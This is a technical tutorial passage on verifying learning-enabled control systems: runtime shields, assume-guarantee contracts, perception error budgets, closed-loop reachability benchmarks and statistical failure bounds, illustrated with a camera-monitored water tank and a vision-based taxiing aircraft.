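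The engineer then needs a proof about the backup instead of a winning region. The backup is also fast, because it makes a single comparison. However, the shield intervenes more often. If the policy proposes "on" at level 6, the level could reach 8, which is safe but outside the range covered by the proof, so the backup keeps the pump off. Some systems have no suitable backup. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a default safe action isn't always available in complex environments.

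### Correcting a number

If the pump's flow is adjustable, the shield has to choose a number for it. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) build shields for specifications that combine temporal operators with comparisons between numbers. Before deployment, an ordinary LTL tool computes the winning region from an abstraction that keeps only whether each comparison is true and how the comparisons depend on each other.

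At run time, the shield works out which comparisons the proposed number makes true. If the winning region allows that combination of comparisons, the shield outputs the number unchanged. Otherwise, it picks an allowed combination and uses an SMT solver to find a number that satisfies it.

Their example uses whole numbers. If the input $x$ is below 10, the next output $y$ must be above 9, and if $x$ is at least 10, the current output must be at most $x$. For the inputs 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, a controller returns 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The shield accepts the first four outputs. The last output must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only whole number that meets both conditions.

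Usually several numbers are safe, and the solver can search for the one nearest to the proposal. For a tank with an adjustable flow from 0 to 2, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } |v' - v| \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le v' \le 2,\quad 2 - x \le v' \le 9 - x$$

where $v$ is the proposed flow and $v'$ the corrected one. At level 1.5 the flow must be at least 0.5, so the shield changes a proposal of 0.2 to 0.5. An on-off shield would have had to use 2.

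The nearest safe value changes the policy's decision as little as possible, but it usually lies at the edge of the safe range. With a flow of 0.5 and a draw of 1, the level ends at exactly 1, which leaves no room for error. If the level had to stay strictly above 1, there would be no nearest safe value, because there is no smallest flow above 0.5.

The shield can also follow one synthesised controller instead of the whole winning region. If actions are numerical, the policy can still choose any value that makes the same comparisons true as the controller's action. Following one controller would be pointless with an on-off pump, since the shield would overrule the policy whenever it disagreed with the controller. Such a shield is faster to compute but overrides some safe values.

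On 13 specifications, the shield took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce its output, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for an earlier method. Finding the nearest safe value took about 0.17 milliseconds. Rodríguez and colleagues measured only computing time, not how much the shield reduces a policy's performance.

### When no safe action is left

Kim and colleagues call a shield proper if it can return a safe action in every state. They check this before deployment by asking whether

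$$\forall o\ \forall h\ \exists a:\ \varphi(a, o, h)$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $h$ is the shield's memory, $a$ is the action and $\varphi$ contains the safety rules. Memory makes the check harder. If rules can carry numbers from one step to the next without restriction, no algorithm can always decide realizability. Kim and colleagues therefore require that the current state and action fully determine the facts about the next state that the rules mention.

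They tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses an unknown room using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. One set of rules prevents collisions. For example, the robot may not turn right if certain distances are too short. Another rule stops the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. The shield divides the actions into a grid of cells to compare them.

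The loop rule can conflict with the collision rules, because it forbids a robot that has stopped in front of a wall from standing still again. With a memory of 100 steps and only three action cells, the shield ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells it never ran out, but the rules still failed the realizability check, because a robot that stayed in one place could use up all 30 cells within the 100 remembered steps.

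The robot may never get into such a situation. The check covers every combination of observation and memory, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a shielded robot may be unable to reach some of them. A winning region is less strict, since it allows states without a safe action as long as the system can avoid them.

If the check fails, the engineer needs to know why. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of environment moves that defeats every possible shield. In their example, with whole numbers, an input $x$ below 2 requires the next output $y$ to be above 1, and an input of at least 2 requires the current output to be below $x$. For two steps, the question to the solver is

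$$\exists x_0, x_1\ \forall y_0, y_1:\ \neg(\varphi_0 \wedge \varphi_1)$$

where $\varphi_0$ and $\varphi_1$ are the rules at each step. The solver returns $x_0 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$. The second output would have to be above 1 and below 2, and no whole number is. If fractions were allowed, a constant output of 1.5 would satisfy the rules.

This explanation is unconditional, meaning that the environment's moves don't depend on the system's, as they would in a conditional explanation. For the tank with draws of up to 3, an unconditional explanation is that users draw 3 in every step, which takes the level below 1 within nine steps from anywhere in the band. From level 9, users can break the limits within six steps, but only if they choose each draw after seeing the pump command. This conditional explanation is shorter but harder to understand.

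Explanations can also reveal an unrealistic assumption. In a drone example, one explanation showed that the specification allowed wind too strong for any controller to handle. Another relied on the wind reversing from one step to the next, which an engineer might reasonably rule out.

For each of 16 variants of industrial specifications, searching for unconditional explanations of up to 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Searching for conditional explanations of up to 10 steps took 6 to 90 minutes, and only half of the searches finished when the limit was 20 steps. The faster search can miss unrealizable specifications, because some of them have no unconditional explanation.

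### Safety and success in tests

Kim and colleagues tested their robot shield on five policies, with 500 runs for each setting. They trained the policies without a shield. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its target, followed by the share in which it collided:

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with nearest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
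| Expert A | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Expert B | 88%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Moderate A | 77%, 1% | 76%, 0% | 79%, 0% | 80%, 0% |
| Moderate B | 85%, 4% | 85%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Expert A without lidar | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

For the four ordinary policies, the shield lowered the success rate by at most one percentage point, which is less than the variation between repetitions. With the loop rule, they did slightly better than without a shield. The policy without lidar shows why the loop rule is useful. Under the collision rules alone, it stopped crashing but moved back and forth until time ran out in 60% of runs.

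The remaining 1% of collisions happened because the robot's sensors did not detect everything around it. The lidar has 23 beams about 15 degrees apart, and Kim and colleagues say that more beams would prevent these collisions.

They also tried training policies with a penalty for collisions instead of using a shield. They call this a marginal improvement over ordinary training, but these policies collided in 5% to 9% of runs, more often than the unshielded experts.

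In a separate test with four agents crossing the same space, the shield reduced collisions from 35–49% to zero and raised success from 53–66% to at least 93%. The baseline is weak, however, because the agents had no training in avoiding each other.

Kim and colleagues list computing time as an open problem. Their shield stops searching for the nearest safe action after a time limit and accepts any safe action, but their algorithm sets no limit on the time it takes to find one. The shield could therefore miss a deadline, so a real-time system would still need a fast backup.

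### Running the shield only where it is needed

Corsi and colleagues tested five policies in Particle World with and without a shield that checks every action. The policies collided in 0.2% to 0.6% of cases without the shield and never with it. Episodes took 31 to 40 times as long to compute with the shield, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. The low collision rate without the shield suggests that many of those changes were unnecessary.

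Their remedy is to run the shield only where the policy might be unsafe. A sampling program first divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates which are safe. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove that the policy obeys the safety rules throughout each region estimated to be safe. Any region where the proof fails counts as unsafe.

This left about 60,000 unsafe regions in Particle World, and searching through them at every step would take too long. The method therefore merges them into fewer, larger regions. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

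| | Particle World | Robot navigation with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time with full shield | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Share of steps with guided shield active | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Computing time with guided shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Evidence for the regions without a shield | proof | sampling |

Computing times are relative to the same policy without a shield. In the navigation task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic and the savings don't show what a fully proved version would achieve.

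The guided shield's map of safe regions applies to only one network, so the engineer has to repeat the verification after retraining. In Particle World, verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy. The proofs must also account for rounding errors in the deployed network. A full shield avoids both requirements because it checks each action the network chooses.

### What a shield cannot protect against

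A shield enforces the rules exactly as written, even if they are wrong. To illustrate their notation, Kim and colleagues describe an agent on a line that must never go below 0. Their rule forbids any step less than −1 when the agent's position is below 1. A shield built from this rule would allow a step of −1 from position 0.5, which takes the agent to −0.5.

The model of the environment can be wrong too. The tank's shield allows "off" at level 2 because users draw at most 1 in the model. If they actually draw 1.2, the level falls to 0.8. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from a simulated grid world, so the shield's users don't have to write or inspect it. This makes mistakes in the model less likely, but a real tank has no program from which to generate a model.

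Other methods need less prior knowledge. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* infers a model while the system runs. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall, 2024) uses an approximate model and offers probabilistic guarantees. Neither approach can be expected to rule out a danger missing from its model.

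A shield can also change what a policy learns. Suppose the policy proposes "off" at level 1.5 during training and a post-shield switches the pump on. If the training program credits the good outcome to "off", the policy learns to propose "off" at low levels. This does no harm while the shield is present, but the policy would be dangerous without it. Recording the action the pump carried out avoids this mistake, but the policy still gets no experience of what "off" would have done.

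A shield can help an agent learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports that a shield that assumes the worst about an adversary lets the agent concentrate on its task, without first learning by trial and error how to avoid being caught. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) also reports more efficient learning with its shields. However, an agent that never had to learn avoidance may depend on the shield permanently, and an engineer who wants to remove the shield later would have to test or verify the policy again.

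For the tank, the most serious problem is that the shield needs an accurate reading of the level. Suppose it uses the camera network's reading, as the policy does. If the true level is 1.5 and the network returns 2.5, the policy may propose "off". From the same wrong reading, the shield calculates that the level can't fall below 1.5 and accepts the command, but the true level can fall to 0.5.

The robot experiment does not test this case. The policy without lidar collided in 78% of runs, but its shield still had lidar. The tank's shield could have a similar advantage over its policy if a float switch signalled to the shield when the water was low.

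Without a second sensor, the shield must allow for every level consistent with the reading. Carr, Jansen and colleagues study shields for agents that observe only part of the state and have a partial model of the environment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. In the tank, if the reading can be wrong by up to 0.5, the shield should accept "off" only for readings of at least 2.5. That limit is safe only if the error bound also holds for the pictures the camera takes in operation, including through a fogged lens.

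## Combining component guarantees into a system guarantee

Each part of the tank system now has its own guarantee. The network's reading is within $e$ of the true level, the flow from a running pump is within $\eta$ of 2, and the decision logic keeps the level between 1 and 9 decimetres, but only while the other two guarantees hold. A proof about the whole system therefore has to show that the rest of the system meets each component's assumptions.

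### The assume-guarantee rule

Assume-guarantee reasoning, which goes back to Pnueli, lets an engineer replace a component with a simple description of it. Let $M_1$ be the decision logic together with the water, $M_2$ the camera with its network, and $P$ the property that the level stays between 1 and 9. The description $A$ of the camera and network is the inequality $|y - x| \le e$. The rule is

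$$\frac{M_1 \parallel A \models P \qquad\quad \mathcal{T}(M_2) \subseteq \mathcal{T}(A)}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P}$$

where $\parallel$ means that two parts run together and $\mathcal{T}(M)$ is the set of runs that $M$ can produce. If both statements above the line are true, so is the one below it.

To see why, suppose a run of the complete system violated $P$. The component $M_2$ can produce the camera's part of that run, so $A$ allows it by the second premise. Then $M_1$ together with $A$ could produce the same run, which contradicts the first premise.

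*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves this for communicating programs, and also proves the converse, that a suitable $A$ exists whenever the complete system satisfies $P$. The proof of the converse takes $A$ to be $M_2$, which doesn't help an engineer because proving the first premise is then the original problem. A useful $A$ is much simpler than the component it describes. In the tank example, $A$ is one inequality, while the network it describes may have millions of parameters.

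For systems with a camera, usually only the first premise can be proved. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, therefore proves the first and checks the second by sampling. It helps to treat the camera and the network as one component, because its output is then a position estimate, which an engineer can compare with the true position. If they were separate components, the interface between them would be an image, which is impractical to specify.

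### When components rely on each other

In the rule above, $M_2$ has to satisfy $A$ on its own, without $M_1$. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that this simplest form doesn't support circular reasoning. The tank example needs circular reasoning if the bound on the network covers only pictures of levels between 1 and 9. The network's bound then depends on the decision logic keeping the level in that band, which in turn depends on the network's bound.

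This circular dependency is harmless because the two components take turns. The level starts in the band, so the first reading is within $e$ and the decision logic picks a safe command. That keeps the next level in the band, so the next reading is also within $e$, and so on. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses the same kind of induction for synthesised components that depend on each other. The induction works if no component has to assume anything about another's next state, and no component can reach a point where it has kept its guarantee so far but can no longer keep it.

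Circular reasoning about components can fail without a delay between each assumption and the guarantee that depends on it. Suppose each of two valves guarantees to be open in every step in which the other is open. Each valve's guarantee is then the other's assumption, but we can't conclude that both are always open, because both guarantees also hold if both valves stay closed forever. Now suppose each valve guarantees to be open in a step if the other was open in all earlier steps. The first step has no earlier steps, so both valves must be open in it. They must then also be open in the second step and in every later one.

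*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops an algebra of such contracts for generalised Moore machines. An ordinary Moore machine's output depends only on its current state, which provides the necessary delay.

A delay doesn't make circular reasoning valid for liveness properties. Suppose the pump will eventually report that it is ready if the decision logic eventually sends a start command, and the decision logic will eventually send the command if the pump eventually reports that it is ready. Both can wait forever without breaking a guarantee. The induction for safety properties works because a broken guarantee has a first step at which it breaks, but no single step breaks an "eventually". According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Stark gave a rule for liveness properties that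 don't depend on each other in a circle, and McMillan later gave one for circular reasoning about liveness. An engineer can often avoid the problem by making one component act without waiting for the other. For example, the pump could report that it is ready within a minute of being switched on, whatever the decision logic does.

### The tank's error budget

Suppose the decision logic uses only the current reading $y$. The level can then be anywhere from $y - e$ to $y + e$.

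- Leaving the pump off is safe at levels of at least 2, as before, so $y$ must be at least $2 + e$.
- Running the pump raises the level by up to $2 + \eta$. This is safe if the highest possible level is at most $7 - \eta$, so $y$ must be at most $7 - \eta - e$.

Running the pump can't lower the level as long as $\eta$ is at most 1, because the flow is then at least as large as the largest draw. Every reading therefore has a safe command exactly when $2 + e \le 7 - \eta - e$, that is, when

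$$2e + \eta \le 5.$$

With $e = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the left side is 4.5, and the decision logic can use any threshold from 4 to 4.5. With $e = 2.3$, the left side is 5.1, which exceeds the limit, and neither command is safe at a reading of 4.25. The level could be as low as 1.95, and "off" could then lower it to 0.95, or as high as 6.55, and "on" could then raise it to 9.05.

The network's error counts twice because a reading can be too high or too low, whereas the pump's error matters only at the upper limit. The inequality also shows where an improvement is easiest. With $e = 2.3$, the pump's error may be at most 0.4. A fourth solver step lowers that error from 0.5 to about 0.25, which makes the tank safe again without changing the network. A stronger assumption about demand would also help, because the right side of the inequality would rise to 5.5 if users drew at most 0.5.

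A controller that remembers earlier readings can do better. Suppose $e$ is 2.3, the previous reading was 6, and the pump then stayed off. The level was at least 3.7 and is now at least 2.7, so the pump can stay off at a reading of 4.25. Memory does not help if 4.25 is the first reading.

With $e = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the contracts fit together as follows:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
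| Camera and network | level from 1 to 9, clean lens, stated lighting | reading within 2 of the level |
| Pump and solver | time for three solver steps before each deadline | flow within 0.5 of 2 when on, and 0 when off |
| Decision logic | both guarantees above, draw from 0 to 1, level from 1 to 9 now | level from 1 to 9 one step later |

When the engineer combines the contracts, the assumptions that another component guarantees disappear. No component guarantees the assumptions about the clean lens, the lighting, the demand, the starting level or the solver's computing time, so these remain as conditions. The combined claim is that the level stays between 1 and 9 forever if they all hold.

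Relaxing the condition on computing time requires a much more accurate network. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, study systems that sometimes miss a deadline, under limits such as "never more than one miss in a row". After a miss, such systems commonly repeat the last command. In the tank, every command would then have to be safe for two steps. "Off" would need a reading of at least $3 + e$ and "on" a reading of at most $5 - 2\eta - e$, so the budget would shrink to $e + \eta \le 1$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the largest tolerable error of the network falls from 2.25 to 0.5. Buying a faster processor is probably easier than improving the network that much.

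### How errors grow around the loop

An error in one reading changes the next level and therefore the next reading. Whether such errors die out depends on the loop. Take the adjustable pump with a flow of $0.5 + (5 - y)/8$ per step, and let users draw a steady 0.5. Compare a run with exact readings and a run whose readings are wrong by up to $e$. If the levels differ by $\Delta$ in one step, they differ in the next by at most

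$$\tfrac{7}{8}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{8}e.$$

If the runs start at the same level, the difference never exceeds $e$, however long they last. A system such as an upright pole on a cart tends to magnify small differences until its controller corrects them. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 7/8 and each step added an error of 0.1, the difference could exceed 100 after 50 steps.

With the on-off pump, two runs that are close together can separate suddenly. If the threshold is 4.5 and the readings are exact, levels of 4.49 and 4.51 lead to opposite commands and are almost 2 apart one step later. Both runs still stay in the band, so for this tank it is better to base a proof on a set of levels that the system never leaves than on the distance between two runs.

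Xu and colleagues measure safety by the distance from the ideal run and by the diameter of the reachable set, the set of all states the system could be in at a given time. They prefer these measures to stability because a stable system can still swing dangerously before it settles.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains all the reachable states, but also some that the real system can't reach. Suppose the adjustable pump has exact readings and the level starts between 4 and 6. The next level is $x + (5 - x)/8$, so it lies between 4.125 and 5.875. Simple interval arithmetic bounds the net inflow between −0.125 and 0.125, then adds this to the interval from 4 to 6 and gets 3.875 to 6.125. This interval is too wide because the calculation treats the inflow as independent of the level, when it is actually positive only below 5. The real interval shrinks by an eighth in every step,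 while the computed one grows by an eighth. After 12 steps, the real level is within about 0.2 of 5, but the computed interval runs from 0.89 to 9.11 and the proof fails.

A similar loss occurs when a set rotates. If an axis-aligned square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest axis-aligned box around it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the original square. If an analysis encloses the result in a new box after each of eight such rotations, the final box is 16 times as wide as the square, even though the eight rotations return the square to its original position.

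As with neural networks, the remedy is to keep the dependence between quantities, here by writing the next level as $0.625 + 0.875x$, or to divide the starting set into small pieces.

### What tools can prove about closed loops

The 2026 edition of an annual competition tested four such tools on 12 benchmarks, each with a neural network controlling a physical system. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list the results by instance, since some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions. The totals for the three tools that analysed the benchmarks as specified are:

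| Tool | Instances reported | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The results are essentially the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach has become faster. One of CORA's proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers a starting set with only 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of the volume. The network in that benchmark acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these 500 rounds of interaction between network and physics make the computed set too large for most tools.

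No tool proved a spacecraft docking manoeuvre safe. Simulations looked stable, but the reachable set computed by CORA grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the nonlinear safety condition. For a quadcopter with twelve state variables, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after the starting set was made 100 times narrower in each varying dimension.

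How a controller is trained also affects how long these proofs take. On a task where a robot must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds for an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained to be robust.

The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously, while in the benchmarks the network updates it only at fixed intervals. On a single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved the property. The results are consistent because they concern different systems. An engineer who combines a closed-loop proof with a timing guarantee has to make sure that both use the same timing.

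One benchmark comes from aircraft collision avoidance. VerticalCAS advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. It uses nine small networks, and the previous advice determines which one runs. At the start, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below. For the next ten seconds, the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet. The tools tried four initial rates of descent, and two fixed rules for how strongly the pilot responds within the permitted range:

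| Initial descent | Medium response | Least helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proved | proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | proved | violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | violated | violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | violated | violated |

For the two fastest descents, the fault lies in the specification's starting conditions, because no advice from the network could have prevented the failure. The strongest permitted response is an acceleration of a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even if the pilot applies it immediately, an aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second loses 29.5 feet in two seconds, which reduces a gap of 129 feet to 99.5. The benchmark is also stricter than a real near miss, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

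The networks in this competition have at most a thousand neurons, and they receive the exact state of the system. For a loop with a camera, the engineer still needs a contract for perception.

### Contracts for perception

A fixed error bound is the simplest perception contract, but it is often stricter than the system needs. Suppose the tank's threshold is 4.5 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The pump command is unsafe only if the level is below 2 and the reading is at least 4.5, or if the level is above 6.5 and the reading is below 4.5. Between 2 and 6.5 both commands are safe, so the network could return any number. The requirement is tightest just below 2, where a reading may be nearly 2.5 too high, and just above 6.5, where it may be about 2 too low. At level 9 it may be 4.5 too low.

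This is the weakest contract that works with this controller, and a network with large errors in the middle of the band may satisfy it even if it fails the fixed bound. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) generates assumptions for a camera-guided aircraft from a finite model of the controller and the aircraft's motion. However, such a contract applies to only one controller, so if an engineer moves the tank's threshold to 4, a network that met the old contract may violate the new one.

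A second approach fits the contract to data. The engineer collects pictures with known levels, divides the levels and lighting conditions into regions, and records the range of the network's readings in each region. A wider range is more likely to contain every reading the network returns, a property Miao and colleagues call conformance, but it also makes it harder for the controller to be safe for every reading in the range. If no range meets both requirements, the engineer can use smaller regions or exclude a condition from the claim.

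*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) automates this refinement and applies it to two simulated flight systems with 6 and 12 dimensions, an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. The method can also identify conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. Conformance remains an empirical claim, however, because a range that contains all the samples may not contain the next reading.

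A third approach replaces the fixed ranges with counts of how often each mistake occurs. A confusion matrix has a row for each true state and a column for each estimate, and each cell contains the number of test pictures with that combination. Its rows and columns should reflect distinctions that matter to the controller. For the tank, three rows (levels below 2, from 2 to 6.5, and above 6.5) and two columns (readings below 4.5 and at least 4.5) are enough. Only two of the six combinations are dangerous. If 2 of 10,000 pictures of levels below 2 give a reading of at least 4.5, the estimated probability of that mistake is 0.0002 per step.

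A probabilistic model checker can then compute how likely the whole system is to violate its property, using the probabilities from the matrix in place of the camera and network, along with models of the controller and the physics.

### Taxiing by camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The researchers divided distance into five classes and heading into three, and built the matrices from 11,108 pictures.

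The model checker PRISM calculates the probability of failure by multiplying the probabilities along each path to failure and adding up the products. In one such path, using the published probabilities, the aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight ahead. Mistaken estimates make the controller turn right with a probability of 0.27, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, further mistakes make it turn right again with a probability of 0.037, which takes its heading beyond the limit of 35 degrees. The system therefore has roughly a 1% chance (0.27 × 0.037) of failing in this way within two moves. For 30 steps, PRISM's full calculation took less than a tenth of a second, because the model's size doesn't depend on the network's.

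The matrix also shows why average accuracy is misleading in a closed loop. TaxiNet put 62% of all pictures in the correct distance class, including 84% of those on the centreline but only 25% in the leftmost class and 36% in the rightmost. A few mistakes can therefore move the aircraft to positions where the network makes mistakes more often.

In a follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the data by lighting and found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright pictures and 54% of dark ones. They computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each. This is the highest probability over all starting distributions in which the aircraft is on the line and points straight ahead with a probability of at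 least 0.9.

| First stretch, second stretch | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 |
| dark, dark | 0.551 |
| one matrix for all pictures | 0.307 |

The single matrix gives a probability ten times the correct value for an aircraft in bright light and slightly more than half the correct value for one in the dark. It models the light on the taxiway as changing at random from one step to the next, which never happens.

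Watson and colleagues also extend the assume-guarantee rule to probabilities. Suppose a condition on the distribution of states holds before a stretch, and each type of stretch fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves the surviving runs in a distribution that meets the same condition. Then $k$ stretches in any order fail with a probability of at most

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k.$$

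With $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and four stretches, the bound is 48%. The condition on the distribution is necessary because an aircraft that has survived one dark stretch may enter the next one far from the line. The bound can be loose, but it doesn't require the engineer to know the sequence of conditions in advance.

For a simulated race car with a laser scanner, the same method gave a worst-case probability of failure of 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns. The car might be acceptable on a clockwise track but would need more work for a counterclockwise one.

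### What a failure probability is worth

Suppose the tank's network exceeds its error bound with probability $10^{-4}$ at each step. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Over 3,600 steps, or two and a half days at one step per minute, that sum is 0.36. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.30. The proof does not cover a run in which the network exceeds its error bound, although this may not cause a violation, since large errors are harmless in the middle of the band.

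To keep the total at 1%, the probability per step must be at most $0.01/3{,}600$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$. Showing this by testing takes a large sample. If the true probability were $p$, a test with $n$ independent pictures would find no failure with a probability of $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} \approx 1.08 \text{ million}.$$

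At one picture a minute, the test would take two years, and every picture would need an independent measurement of the level. If one picture failed, the number of pictures needed would rise to about 1.7 million.

By this standard, the TaxiNet data set is small. Even if the network had made no mistakes on the 11,108 pictures, an engineer could conclude only that its error rate is below about $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$. Empty cells in a confusion matrix raise the same problem. The network mistook none of the 2,101 pictures in one heading class for the opposite class, so this mistake has probability zero in the model, but the data are compatible with a probability of up to 0.14%.

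Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the whole system, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, so the intervals don't account for unseen mistakes. This calculation was also much slower than the one with fixed probabilities and could handle no more than four steps within two hours.

### Correlated errors and changed conditions

The sample size above assumes independent pictures. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second takes 1.08 million in 12 hours. But suppose the network fails only when there is condensation on the lens, and condensation lasts all day whenever it forms. The 1.08 million pictures then amount to a single one-day trial. One day without failures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with condensation on up to 95% of days.

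The union bound remains valid when errors are correlated during operation, but the errors are concentrated in fewer periods. If errors occur at an average rate of $10^{-4}$ but always in runs of 36, only about 1% of periods of 3,600 steps contain any, and in those periods the network is wrong 36 times in a row. If it keeps returning 5 while the lens is fogged, the pump stays off, and at full demand a level of 5 falls below 1 in the fifth step.

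A change in conditions can invalidate the estimate. Suppose the test pictures all came through a clean lens, but in operation one picture in 1,000 comes through a fogged one. If the network fails on every fogged picture, its failure probability is at least 0.001 per step, over 300 times the required rate. To claim a rate of a few in a million, an engineer has to know the conditions of use almost as precisely. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution and independent samples. Separate matrices for bright and dark conditions remove one source of error, but someone still has to list the conditions and collect data for each.

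### Monitoring the assumptions

Since these assumptions can fail, it makes sense to check them while the system runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules that use the values of TaxiNet's neurons to predict when an estimate is likely to be wrong. Of the 11,108 pictures, 82% passed this check. Accuracy on those pictures was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 66% for distance, up from 62%. Model checking also gave lower probabilities of failure for the system with the check.

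If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a fixed number of failures in a row, set to ten in the published model. If each picture fails independently with probability 0.179, ten failures in a row have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, so aborting appears extremely rare. But ten pictures taken in quick succession show almost the same scene. If glare causes the first to fail, it will probably cause the others to fail too, so the system could abort far more often than the model predicts.

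At run time, only the reading is available, so Miao and colleagues use the perception contract to compute every state that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest one. For cruise control, this could mean assuming the shortest possible distance to the car ahead. In the scenarios that the method corrected, the car took only 2.8% longer to finish on average. The tank doesn't always have a single riskiest state. With $e = 2.3$, a reading of 4.25 could mean that the tank is nearly empty or nearly full, and these require opposite commands.

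With a monitor, the engineer has to bound only the probability of failures that the monitor misses. If the network makes excessive errors with a probability of $10^{-4}$ per step and the monitor detects 99% of them, undetected errors occur with a probability of $10^{-6}$ per step. Over 3,600 steps, the union bound is then 0.36% instead of 36%. But to show the 99% detection rate with 95% confidence, the engineer has to test the monitor on about 300 independent failures without a miss, and collecting that many at a rate of $10^{-4}$ takes about three million pictures. Monitoring therefore reduces the testing needed only if the engineer can produce failures deliberately, for instance by fogging the lens, and if these resemble the failures that occur in use.

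Detection also has to come early enough for a fallback, such as a shield with its own sensor, to act. A flow meter can detect that users have drawn 1.2 instead of 1, but only after the water has left the tank. With $e = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a threshold of 4 leaves no margin at the lower limit. The pump may then be off at a level of 2, and a draw of 1.2 takes the water to 0.8, below the limit. A threshold of 4.25 leaves a margin of 0.25 at both limits. The pump is then off only at levels of at least 2.25, so the same draw leaves at least 1.05, and the flow meter detects the broken assumption while the tank is still within its limits.

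## Judging guarantees claimed for systems with general-purpose models

The claim about the tank comes with a list of conditions, such as a clean lens and a limit on demand. Claims about systems that contain a general-purpose model, such as a language model that answers questions, writes code and operates other software, often come without such a list. A reviewer who reads that one of these systems is "verified" should ask:

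- Which property did somebody prove?
- Under which assumptions does it hold?
- Which artefact is the proof about: a design on paper, the source code or the program that runs?
- Which tools and people could have let a mistake through?
- What happens when an assumption fails?

### A proof of which model replied

A company that sells access to a model could answer some requests with a cheaper one, and its customers couldn't tell. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a possible remedy that Anthropic built with EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

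The property is narrow, since the right model can still give a false or dangerous reply. This narrowness also explains why a proof is possible for so large a network, when neural network verifiers struggle beyond a few million parameters. Those verifiers have to cover every input in a set, whereas FlashProve covers a single calculation. Even so, the overhead compared with ordinary use was about 72 times per GPU.

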